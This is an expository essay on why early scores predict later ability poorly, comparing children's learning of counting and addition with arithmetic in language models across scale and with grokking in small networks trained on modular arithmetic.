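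The insight theory is less able to explain what children understand after they pass. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 children who had learned the cardinal principle by Wynn's criteria. Many did not know which of two numbers in their own count list was larger, or that neighbouring numbers differ by one. They did better with numbers around five than around 25, even when they could count past 30, although an insight about the whole list should have applied to both ranges.

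In a typical test, an experimenter adds one block to a box of five and asks whether it now holds six or seven. Children often master this for small numbers long before large ones. In *Starting small*, Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues give the example of children who know that one more than "five" is "six" but cannot say the same of "twenty-five" and "twenty-six", although they can recite both in order. They say children learn the general rule at around age six, at least two years after most American children can count a set.

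Carey and Barner describe another failure, in an experiment with 60 children who had recently passed Give-N. The children learned to pick the picture with "ten" animals from a pair, such as ten and 20. When the pictures showed new animals in new arrangements, they chose correctly between ten and 20 only 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though they could see the difference between the two sets. Someone who tested them only on the training pictures would have concluded that they knew what ten looks like. Carey and Barner now think that children who pass Give-N may at first be following a "blind procedure", and that they gradually learn why it works.

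The questions about boxes may be unfair, because to add one to five a child has to start counting at five, and many can only start at one. In *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, Wege, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) avoided this problem with a version of Give-N in which three- and four-year-olds added objects one at a time to a hidden set. Most could produce the same numbers as when everything was visible, so a two-knower, for instance, could build a hidden set of two. Wege and colleagues conclude that children understand adding one to small numbers before they understand counting in general, and may extend this understanding through practice. This fits the gradual account, but infants can already keep track of up to three hidden objects, so a child might build a small hidden set without thinking about the number list.

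Other tests detect partial knowledge that Give-N misses. Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, showed 143 children, aged three years and nine months on average, two pictures and asked which had, say, four ducks. The children did better when the numbers were small and when the two sets differed by a larger ratio. Earlier pointing tests had found that children knew something about numbers they could not yet produce, at least among those who knew "two" or more. Pointing is easier because a child can sometimes rule out one picture without knowing exactly what the number word means.

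The evidence favours the view that understanding develops gradually. Some children may still quickly learn the procedure for handing over seven toys, but tests four months apart are too infrequent to tell. A single score can't distinguish the procedure from the understanding, and children can acquire them years apart.

### From counting to adding

A child who can count can solve 2 + 9 without learning anything about addition. She counts out two fingers or blocks, counts out nine more, and then counts all 11, which takes 22 number words. An older child starts from the larger number and says "ten, eleven". This requires starting in the middle of the list of number words, which takes practice. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* describes a test of that skill in which children counted from a number such as seven. An answer was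 correct only if the child started there and said the next four numbers in order.

In *How Children Discover New Strategies* (1989), Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins watched children discover the shorter method, counting on from the larger number. They chose four- and five-year-olds who could add but did not yet use this method, and gave them sums several times a week for 11 weeks. Seven of the eight children who finished the study discovered it, some early on and others after many weeks. They generally found it on problems they could already solve the long way, so failure hadn't forced them to look for something better. Most then went back to their old methods much of the time. Late in the study, Siegler and Jenkins introduced sums such as 2 + 21, which are tedious to count out in full, and children who had already discovered the shorter method began using it more often.

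A score for correct answers would have missed most of this, because both methods give 11 for 2 + 9. Siegler and Jenkins could see the change because they recorded how the children solved each problem. Eight children are too few to show how common each path is, but observing the same children repeatedly is the right way to catch a discovery. Tests only at the beginning and end would show that a discovery had happened, but not when.

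More practice can also make a score fall. In *U-Shaped Development in Math* (2007), Nicole McNeil tested children aged seven to 11 on equations such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, where the right answer is 9. A child who adds every number writes 15, and one who adds only the numbers before the equals sign writes 12. Seven-year-olds did better than nine-year-olds, and performance then improved again up to 11. McNeil attributes the dip to children's first years at school, when they practise sums with the total at the end and come to read the equals sign as an instruction to write the total. As that habit gets stronger, unusual equations get harder, an effect called negative transfer. A tester who used only these equations would conclude that two years of school had set the children back, even though they were getting faster at ordinary sums.

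### What a score at age three suggests

At the age of three, 27 of the 34 Belgian children could reliably give at most two objects on the Give-N task. A tester who saw only these scores would probably conclude that most three-year-olds can't count and show little sign of starting.

A forecast of how fast they improve would be even further off. When Rousselle and Vossius saw a child move up by exactly one level between tests, the move took 6.6 months on average. At that rate, a three-year-old who knows "two" would reach "twenty" at nearly 13 and "a hundred" at nearly 57. But many children can count far beyond 20 before they are seven. The forecast fails because the child stops learning each number separately. Once she knows the procedure, she has to learn little more than the next word to use a new number.

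The score also misses the child's recited list of number words, which doesn't improve performance on the Give-N task for a year or more and then becomes part of the counting procedure. This is a small, real example of the synergy that Goertzel and Wigmore worry about, where a part is almost useless until the others are in place. A tester could have found this part by asking the child to recite, but only if they already knew that the list would matter. Otherwise, they might have dismissed it as a nursery rhyme.

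Silver, Elliott and colleagues cite studies in which children who learned number words earlier did better at arithmetic and other number tasks, even years later. A score at age three is therefore still useful as some indication of which children will be ahead at seven, but it is very little help in predicting what any of them will be able to do by then. People who compare two AI systems on an early test may likewise be predicting only which will be ahead, and if so they should not treat the result as a forecast of what either system will be able to do.

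### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested that researchers write a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He pictured the child's brain as a notebook with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", which he hoped would make it easy to program. He guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better one. Turing compared this process to evolution and expected it to be faster.

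Turing's plan depends on being able to tell early which child machine is better. The experimenter might discard a machine that learned slowly at first but would later have overtaken the others, much as a child comes to learn faster than she did at three. Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he said his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also said that a machine could not be taught exactly as a child is, because it might have no legs and so could not be sent out to fill the coal scuttle.

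Adams and colleagues use parts of this idea in their developmental milestones, as do Rosa and Feyereisl in their gradual teaching. Deutsch compares AI development to raising a child, but he cares more about the child's freedom to choose her own goals.

A child who scores poorly at first may still be a capable learner, and a child's score may stay flat while something useful develops. Scores also depend heavily on the test, since the same child can seem to know different amounts when reciting numbers, pointing to objects or handing over toys. These points are useful for testing machines, but they aren't enough to predict that a particular machine will improve as children do. For that purpose, the comparison has several weaknesses.

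Children have some grasp of number before they learn to count. Carey and Barner report that infants can track up to three objects by ten months. Babies also share with other animals an approximate sense of number, which lets them tell a large set from a much larger one. Researchers disagree about how these abilities contribute to counting, though none of them thinks that a two-year-old starts with nothing. Some think that the concept of number itself is inborn, and others that the approximate sense gives number words their first meanings. Carey and Barner reject the second idea because that sense does not include the idea of a next number. A newly built neural network usually has none of these abilities, and a language model that has read millions of worked sums has a quite different head start, so a low score at the beginning means something different for each of them than for a child.

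While their counting scores stay low, children also learn to talk, to handle objects and to work out what adults want from them, and some of this probably helps them learn to count. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, proposes that children discover the natural numbers by learning a language, especially its nouns, number words and the rules for combining them. If she is right, a three-year-old's progress towards counting would be easier to see in the child's speech than in a Give-N score. A general-purpose system is a better match for a child than a machine trained only on sums, because it might have plenty of other learning to draw on. An evaluator would still need to find out whether that learning helps with the task being tested.

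Children take years to learn to count and add, but they see few examples by the standards of machine learning. Piantadosi and colleagues' program needed at most a few hundred examples to reach the counting rule at its typical settings, though it had only one problem to solve and started with the right building blocks. Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2023), who organised BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimated that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Developers train large language models on trillions. A child's learning would look fast if it were plotted against examples instead of age, so a developer whose system still fails after a billion sums can't defend it by pointing to how long children take.

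The comparison between children and machines is weakest as a forecast, because we know how children's counting usually develops but have no such record for a new kind of machine. A parent need not worry about a low Give-N score at age three, since nearly every child with such a score later learns to count. The parent's confidence comes from what happened with other children, and the score adds almost nothing to it.

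From the late 1970s, Tetsuro Matsuzawa and his colleagues in Kyoto taught a chimpanzee called Ai to label sets of objects with numerals. She learned the small numbers one after another, as children do, eventually reaching nine. But she needed long training for new numerals and, unlike children, never worked out the rest for herself. When she knew only one and two, a tester could have given her the same score as a human two-knower. Researchers have to study machines to find out whether slow ones ever take the step that Ai did not, including small neural networks that memorise their training sums long before they can solve new ones.

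## Arithmetic in language models as they grow

Developers train a *base model*, a language model not yet adapted into an assistant, to predict the next token of a text rather than to add. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. Developers follow the model's progress by its *training loss*, its average score on these predictions, where lower is better. Some of the text contains sums, and after "98 plus 45 is", a model that favours "143" has a lower loss than one that assigns every three-digit number the same probability. The training objective therefore slightly rewards addition. It rewards spelling, French and chess notation in the same way, and nobody decides in advance how much of each the model will learn.

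### GPT-3's sums

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of eight language models with between 125 million and 175 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each kind, such as "What is 98 plus 45?". The prompt included 50 solved examples, but the models had no further training. The team used an *exact-match score*, which counts an answer as right only if every part is right.

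| Parameters | Two-digit sums right | Three-digit sums right |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

The largest model also got about a quarter of four-digit sums right and nearly a tenth of five-digit ones.

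Arithmetic scores from only the six smallest models would have led to a poor forecast for the model with 175 billion parameters. Size grew more than 50-fold from the first model to the sixth, while the score on two-digit sums rose by ten percentage points. A straight line through the first and sixth scores, plotted against doublings in size, reaches about 20 per cent at 175 billion parameters, but the actual score was 100 per cent. The same method gives 1.5 per cent for three-digit sums, where the actual score was 80 per cent.

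The largest model had not simply memorised the answers. When Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit sums, they found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from a forgotten carry, which suggests that the model was trying to calculate more than recall. However, the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' arithmetic scores closely follow how often the numbers appear in text. GPT-3 did poorly on large numbers in general but could handle familiar-looking ones, such as those in 12345678 + 87654321.

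The scores also depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. The model with 13 billion parameters got 15 per cent of two-digit sums right with no examples, 73 per cent with one, and 56 per cent with 50. Any of the three could appear on a graph as its score for two-digit addition.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable tasks

Training loss is much more predictable. On logarithmic axes, it falls in almost a straight line as developers add parameters, data and computing power, a pattern called a *scaling law*. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this trend with GPT-3's arithmetic and argued that developers can predict a model's average performance over a broad range of text, but not when the model will gain a specific ability. They likened this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict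 than a particular day.

A language model can get much better at addition without visibly changing its average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 possible answers has a loss of about 10 bits on each of those tokens, and a model that is certain of the right answer has a loss of zero. That improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 bits per token, which is too little to see on a graph.

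Ganguli and colleagues found abrupt changes outside arithmetic too. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25 per cent. The model with 280 billion parameters scored 60 per cent.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds.

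GPT-3's lack of improvement with size on a test called Word in Context misled its developers. In the test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected its architecture or training objective, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later built PaLM, which kept GPT-3's basic design and objective. PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's failure had not shown that the approach was wrong.

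### What an all-or-nothing score hides

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts with a loss that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so

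p = exp(−L(N))

If an answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

accuracy ≈ p^n

whereas the average number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p). For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two ways of scoring give:

| Chance that each digit is right | Average digits right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 of 5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 33% |
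| 0.9 | 4.5 of 5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 4.95 of 5 | 95% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.8 to 0.99 adds less than one correct digit per answer but 62 points to the exact-match score. When per-digit accuracy is low, the exact-match score stays close to zero. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.2, twice the rate of guessing, gets all five digits right in only one sum in 3,125. A test of 2,000 sums would more likely than not record no correct answers. The Belgian children's counting scores looked flat for a similar reason when the pass mark was seven objects.

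Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, roughly the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct an answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, and that accuracy fell with answer length about as the formula predicts.

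"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many claims of emergence came. More than 92 per cent of the claimed abilities appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model rates the right option as most probable and no credit otherwise.

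The formula explains why a smooth improvement can look sudden, but it leaves out how addition works. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the errors are not really independent, and carrying shows why. Anyone who forgets the carry in 65,360 + 16,204 gets 71,564 instead of 81,564, with only one digit wrong. A program that adds each column correctly but drops every carry would get about 5 per cent of random five-digit sums exactly right, and on average about three of the last five digits of its answers would be correct. Once it learns to carry, its exact-match score rises to 100 per cent. That jump reflects a real change of method, but the average number of correct digits rises only from about three to five.

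Most users need the whole answer to be right, since an invoice total with one wrong digit is still wrong. Edit distance also ignores the size of an error, so it treats 81,565 and 91,564 as equally good attempts at 81,564, although one is off by 1 and the other by 10,000. Exact match is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, though counting correct digits better shows a developer whether a weak model is improving.

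GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check of how much the formula explains. If three-digit sums are assumed to have three-digit answers with independent errors, the cube root of each score is the chance of getting one digit right. That chance is about 11 per cent for the smallest model, 21 per cent at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 per cent at 13 billion and 93 per cent at 175 billion. It rises less abruptly than the scores themselves, but it still gains only ten points over the 50-fold increase in size to 6.7 billion parameters, then doubles when the size doubles. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen this step because the 13-billion-parameter model was not among the four they could test. The check is only rough because some of the sums have four-digit answers and one token can hold several digits. If a whole answer is a single token, the formula's exponent is 1 and cannot produce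 a jump.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and called it incomplete at best, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even while the usual scores stayed near chance. They could therefore measure progress that the scores missed, but could not predict the model size at which the scores would rise above chance.

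A threshold can also turn a smooth improvement into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden quantity that rises steadily with the logarithm of model size s:

z = a log s + b

If the test reports only whether z has passed some level τ, the result goes from 0 to 1 at one model size, even though z never jumps. Multiple-choice grade has such a threshold. A tiny increase in the right option's probability can earn full credit if it lifts that option above its nearest rival. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, and the jumps disappeared.

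Some sudden jumps remain even when ability is scored on a continuous scale. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three began to improve markedly only once the training loss fell below a certain level. Since the last two measures change continuously, a threshold in the scoring cannot fully explain the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes from this and later work that the choice of score accounts for some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims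 to have found such a change because several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together. That is some evidence of a reorganisation, but a change in vocabulary does not show that a model can do anything new.

Luck may also produce jumps. Two training runs can differ only in their *random seed*, a number that fixes chance details such as the network's starting values. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested addition models trained with different seeds on numbers of unfamiliar length. Their scores formed two clusters instead of spreading around an average. To rule out an effect of exact-match scoring, the study also measured each model's loss on the worst token of an answer, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters.

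This matters when reading a graph with one model at each size. Suppose that 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of training runs learn to add at five successive sizes. The average over many runs rises by 20 points at each step. A developer who trains one model of each size will usually see a jump from failure to success, but the jump could come at a different size in a second set of runs. A larger model might even fail where a smaller one had succeeded. The evidence for GPT-3's jump between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters comes from one published model of each size. Repeating such runs dozens of times would cost too much, so most of the evidence about the effect of random seeds comes from small models.

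### Training loss as the measure of progress

Developers could try to avoid all this by measuring progress with the loss itself, which is smooth, requires no list of tasks and is related to abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. This held even when the models differed in size, architecture and the way they split text into tokens.

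Equal loss tells a developer that two models can probably do the same things, but not what those things are. To find out whether a certain loss brings addition with it, someone has to train a model that far and give it some sums. A forecast needs a formula that connects the loss to scores on tasks and still works beyond the models already trained. A common choice is

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is the score on the task, x is the loss on text kept out of training, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to small models.

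Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this kind of formula fits. They re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 established tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, as the loss fell, performance got worse, went up and down, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

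Tasks with a good fit in one study did not always have a good fit in another. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, whose models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The first study used fewer answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in the second study, but only because the models' losses were too close together; a trend appeared over the first study's wider range of losses.

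Measuring the loss on different text can even reverse a comparison. Lourie, Hu and Cho studied models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, and compared their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Training on RedPajama seemed to improve scores sooner when they measured the loss on C4, but training on C4 seemed to do so when they measured it on computer code. A loss is an average over some body of text, so whoever picks the text decides how much each kind of prediction counts, just as whoever picks the weights in the table decides how much arithmetic, translation and trip planning count.

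The figure of 39 per cent comes from the tasks and models of a single earlier study, so it is not a general law. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques might overcome the difficulties they found. One possible improvement is to choose the small models' training settings more carefully, such as how far each step may change the parameters, because poor settings can make a good design look bad. *Small-Scale Experiments* tried random settings on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. In the smallest models, 7.9 per cent of the settings brought the loss to within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million parameters. A developer who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the smallest models and a 73 per cent chance with the 134-million-parameter models.

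The scaling law did not show up when researchers tried only four settings at each model size. It was clear with 64 settings, but accurate only with 256. Small models can therefore be more informative than they seem, if researchers test enough settings. Even then, small errors grow when researchers extend the curve to much larger models. The curve also predicts only the loss, and predicting a particular ability from the loss remains the weaker part of the forecast.

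### How models add now

Models much smaller than the full GPT-3 can now do short sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four open base models released in 2024 on simple addition, without adapting them for arithmetic.

| Model | Parameters | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 100% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 99% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 98.5% |

The GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters got 12 per cent of two-digit sums right. Newer models scored much higher. The tests were not identical, but the gap is far too wide for that to be the main reason. Developers had trained the newer models on many times more text, which parameter counts do not show.

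The newer models appear to process a number digit by digit, with separate internal pathways for different positions. Llama 3 does this even though it reads a number such as 147 as a single token. But a model can score perfectly on short sums without having learned addition in general. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested a smaller, roughly 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on numbers of up to nine digits and found that it had not learned one general rule.

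How numbers are written also affects how well a model does arithmetic. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, did well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction after further training on problems with every number split into its digits. GPT-3 had done poorly on these operations. Multiplication remained too hard for GPT-2 even with the extra training.

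Written reasoning helps with addition because a direct answer starts with the leftmost digit, which can depend on carries from the columns to its right. A model that answers 65,360 + 16,204 directly has to begin with the 8, which already includes a carry. If it first writes out each column from right to left, with the carry, it only ever has to add two digits and perhaps a 1. In an early experiment listed by Wei and colleagues, Nye and colleagues trained models to write their intermediate steps in a *scratchpad*. On eight-digit sums, the scratchpad began to help at 40 million parameters. In the same list, GPT-3's ability to add four- and five-digit numbers without written steps emerges at 175 billion, more than 4,000 times as many. The scratchpad models had special training and GPT-3 did not, so the two sizes are not directly comparable. The difference does show that a threshold means little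 without a description of how the model had to answer.

Errors compound over long chains of steps. A model that gets each column right 99 per cent of the time completes a 30-column sum correctly 74 per cent of the time, and needs 99.9 per cent accuracy per column to reach 97 per cent. Alternatively, the model can call a program to do the addition, so that it only has to copy the numbers correctly and ask for the right operation. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tested GPT-3 on sums of up to 30 digits, both with written steps and with callable programs. Many current assistants use both methods, writing out their reasoning on harder problems and running code when they need an exact result. Someone checking an invoice needs the score for the model and its tools together, but that score is little evidence of whether the network itself can add.

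Nobody could have predicted most of this from the GPT-3 graphs, which compared models of different sizes but with the same training text, the same encoding of numbers and the same practice of answering without written steps. With a perfect extrapolation, a developer could have worked out how large a GPT-3 model had to be to add five-digit numbers under those conditions, but later developers reached that ability with smaller models by using more text, written steps and calculators. A network can also learn to add without getting larger, as in *grokking*, when it suddenly succeeds on new sums long after it has memorised its training examples.

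## Small networks that memorise first and generalise much later

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 60 + 50 is 13, and 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of such calculations, and one network learned to divide long after it seemed to have stopped learning.

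The full division table has 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues picked half of them at random for training and held out the rest, so the network had to fill in the missing entries, much as in a Sudoku. The network was a transformer, the kind used in language models, but with only about 400,000 parameters. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12.

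Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training equations right. On the held-out equations, it did about as well as guessing, which is right one time in 97, and barely improved until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on them then climbed and was nearly perfect after almost a million steps. Power and colleagues named this grokking, after a science fiction word for understanding something deeply. At their usual batch size of 512 equations per step, the network would have seen each training equation about 11,000 times before it began to improve on the held-out ones.

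A finer score would not have revealed the progress. Exact-match scoring explains some of the jumps in language models' arithmetic, but in this run even the loss on held-out equations, which changes continuously, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000. Anyone who stopped training at step 50,000 would have had good reason to think the network could only memorise.

Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalisation can begin. With more training data, the two accuracy curves rise closer together. In another task, on ways of rearranging five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent when networks trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the table. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long.

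Some networks had still not generalised when training ended. For x³ + xy² + y on the 97-hour clock, held-out accuracy did not rise sharply within 100,000 steps, even when the networks trained on 95 per cent of the table. They had memorised the training equations without finding any pattern. More training might have helped, but there was no sign of this in their scores.

### Inside a network that adds

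Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one such network to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They examined its parameters and internal signals and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

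The network starts by placing the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, so that the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called a frequency, is how many times the sequence goes round the circle. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines the two inputs with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It does the same for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score of

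cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Going past 112 causes no trouble, because a full turn of the circle changes nothing.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by eight gets only about 1.4. Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. The network's loss rose when they deleted any of the five frequencies, and fell by 70 per cent when they deleted everything else.

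They then applied two new measures to earlier stages of training. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method develops. *Excluded loss* is the network's loss on the training sums without those frequencies. A network that relies on memory doesn't need them, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the general method.

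| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. The adding circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the scores on training and held-out sums hardly changed. Held-out accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the network's answers to unseen sums. The low held-out score was correct, because the network couldn't yet do those sums, but it didn't measure how much of the adding circuit had formed.

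Nanda and colleagues could not have used these measures during the original run, because they took the five frequencies from the finished network. Another run may produce different ones. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained 15 simpler networks from different random seeds and found hardly any overlap in their strongest frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

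### Why generalisation comes late

Much of the explanation involves *weight decay*, a common training setting that penalises large parameters. Training then minimises

L = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and α is the strength of the penalty. Once a network has memorised its training equations, the prediction loss is close to zero, but training can still lower the total by finding a solution with smaller parameters.

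Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit develops faster, so it dominates at first. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. In a simple simulation, these differences in speed and efficiency together produced the usual delay before generalisation. Held-out loss never fell when the researchers made the generalising circuit less efficient, and it fell at once when they made both circuits develop equally fast.

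The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters for each extra equation it stores, whereas a general rule covers new equations with no such increase. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical number of training examples. Below that number, further training favours memorisation.

Varma and colleagues predicted two effects that nobody had reported. In the first, which they called *ungrokking*, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising, and fail on unseen equations, if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. In the second, *semi-grokking*, a network trained on close to the critical number of examples might improve late but only partly. They observed both effects, and in one case of semi-grokking the held-out accuracy stopped at 83 per cent. Confirming these predictions supports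 their explanation more strongly than fitting it to known curves would.

But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division network generalised without any. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or some other restraint on their parameters, while Mehendale and Chopra's simpler networks reached 95 per cent accuracy on held-out sums at around step 13,000 with or without weight decay. Whether weight decay is necessary seems to depend on the type of network and how it is trained.

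Other explanations concern how training starts. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and held-out loss depend on the overall size of the parameters. They could produce a delay on images, language and molecules, and remove it on arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that changing the initial size of the parameters is enough to switch the delay on or off. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) summarises Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis that a network first learns only the simple patterns that its starting state makes easy, and later begins to learn new features.

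These explanations can overlap, and none has to be specific to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. They could also cause the delay by adding irrelevant inputs. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the delay depends on the starting state, the strength of the real pattern, the restraint on the parameters, and the amount of data per input dimension.

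A long delay therefore depends largely on the set-up. It tends to appear when there is just enough data to find the rule, and to disappear when there is plenty. If a system scores poorly on unseen tasks despite a large and varied training set, its developer has less reason to hope for a sudden late improvement than these experiments might suggest.

### Forecasting the jump

Mehendale and Chopra also trained 36 small transformers to add on a 97-hour clock. All of them memorised their training sums within 250 steps. Thirty differed only in their random seeds, and 29 of these generalised, reaching 95 per cent accuracy on held-out sums between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The other one and the six with weaker weight decay had not generalised when training stopped at step 25,000, though some of these seven might have done so later.

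At step 1,000, the scores alone gave little indication of which runs would succeed and which would fail. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, makes the general point that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor held-out accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. A flat curve does not show which. As with children's counting, a good forecast had to draw on other cases. Someone who knew the results of the other runs could have forecast a run's outcome well from its weight decay setting alone.

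Researchers have looked inside the network for a signal to warn of the jump, but some of the proposed signals come too late. One is a fall in *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions that a table of parameters uses. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the fall was steepest about 900 steps after held-out accuracy reached 95 per cent. Forcing the parameters into fewer directions from the start did not make generalisation come earlier, and doing so in one part of the network stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the overall size of the parameters also tends to fall at the jump or after it.

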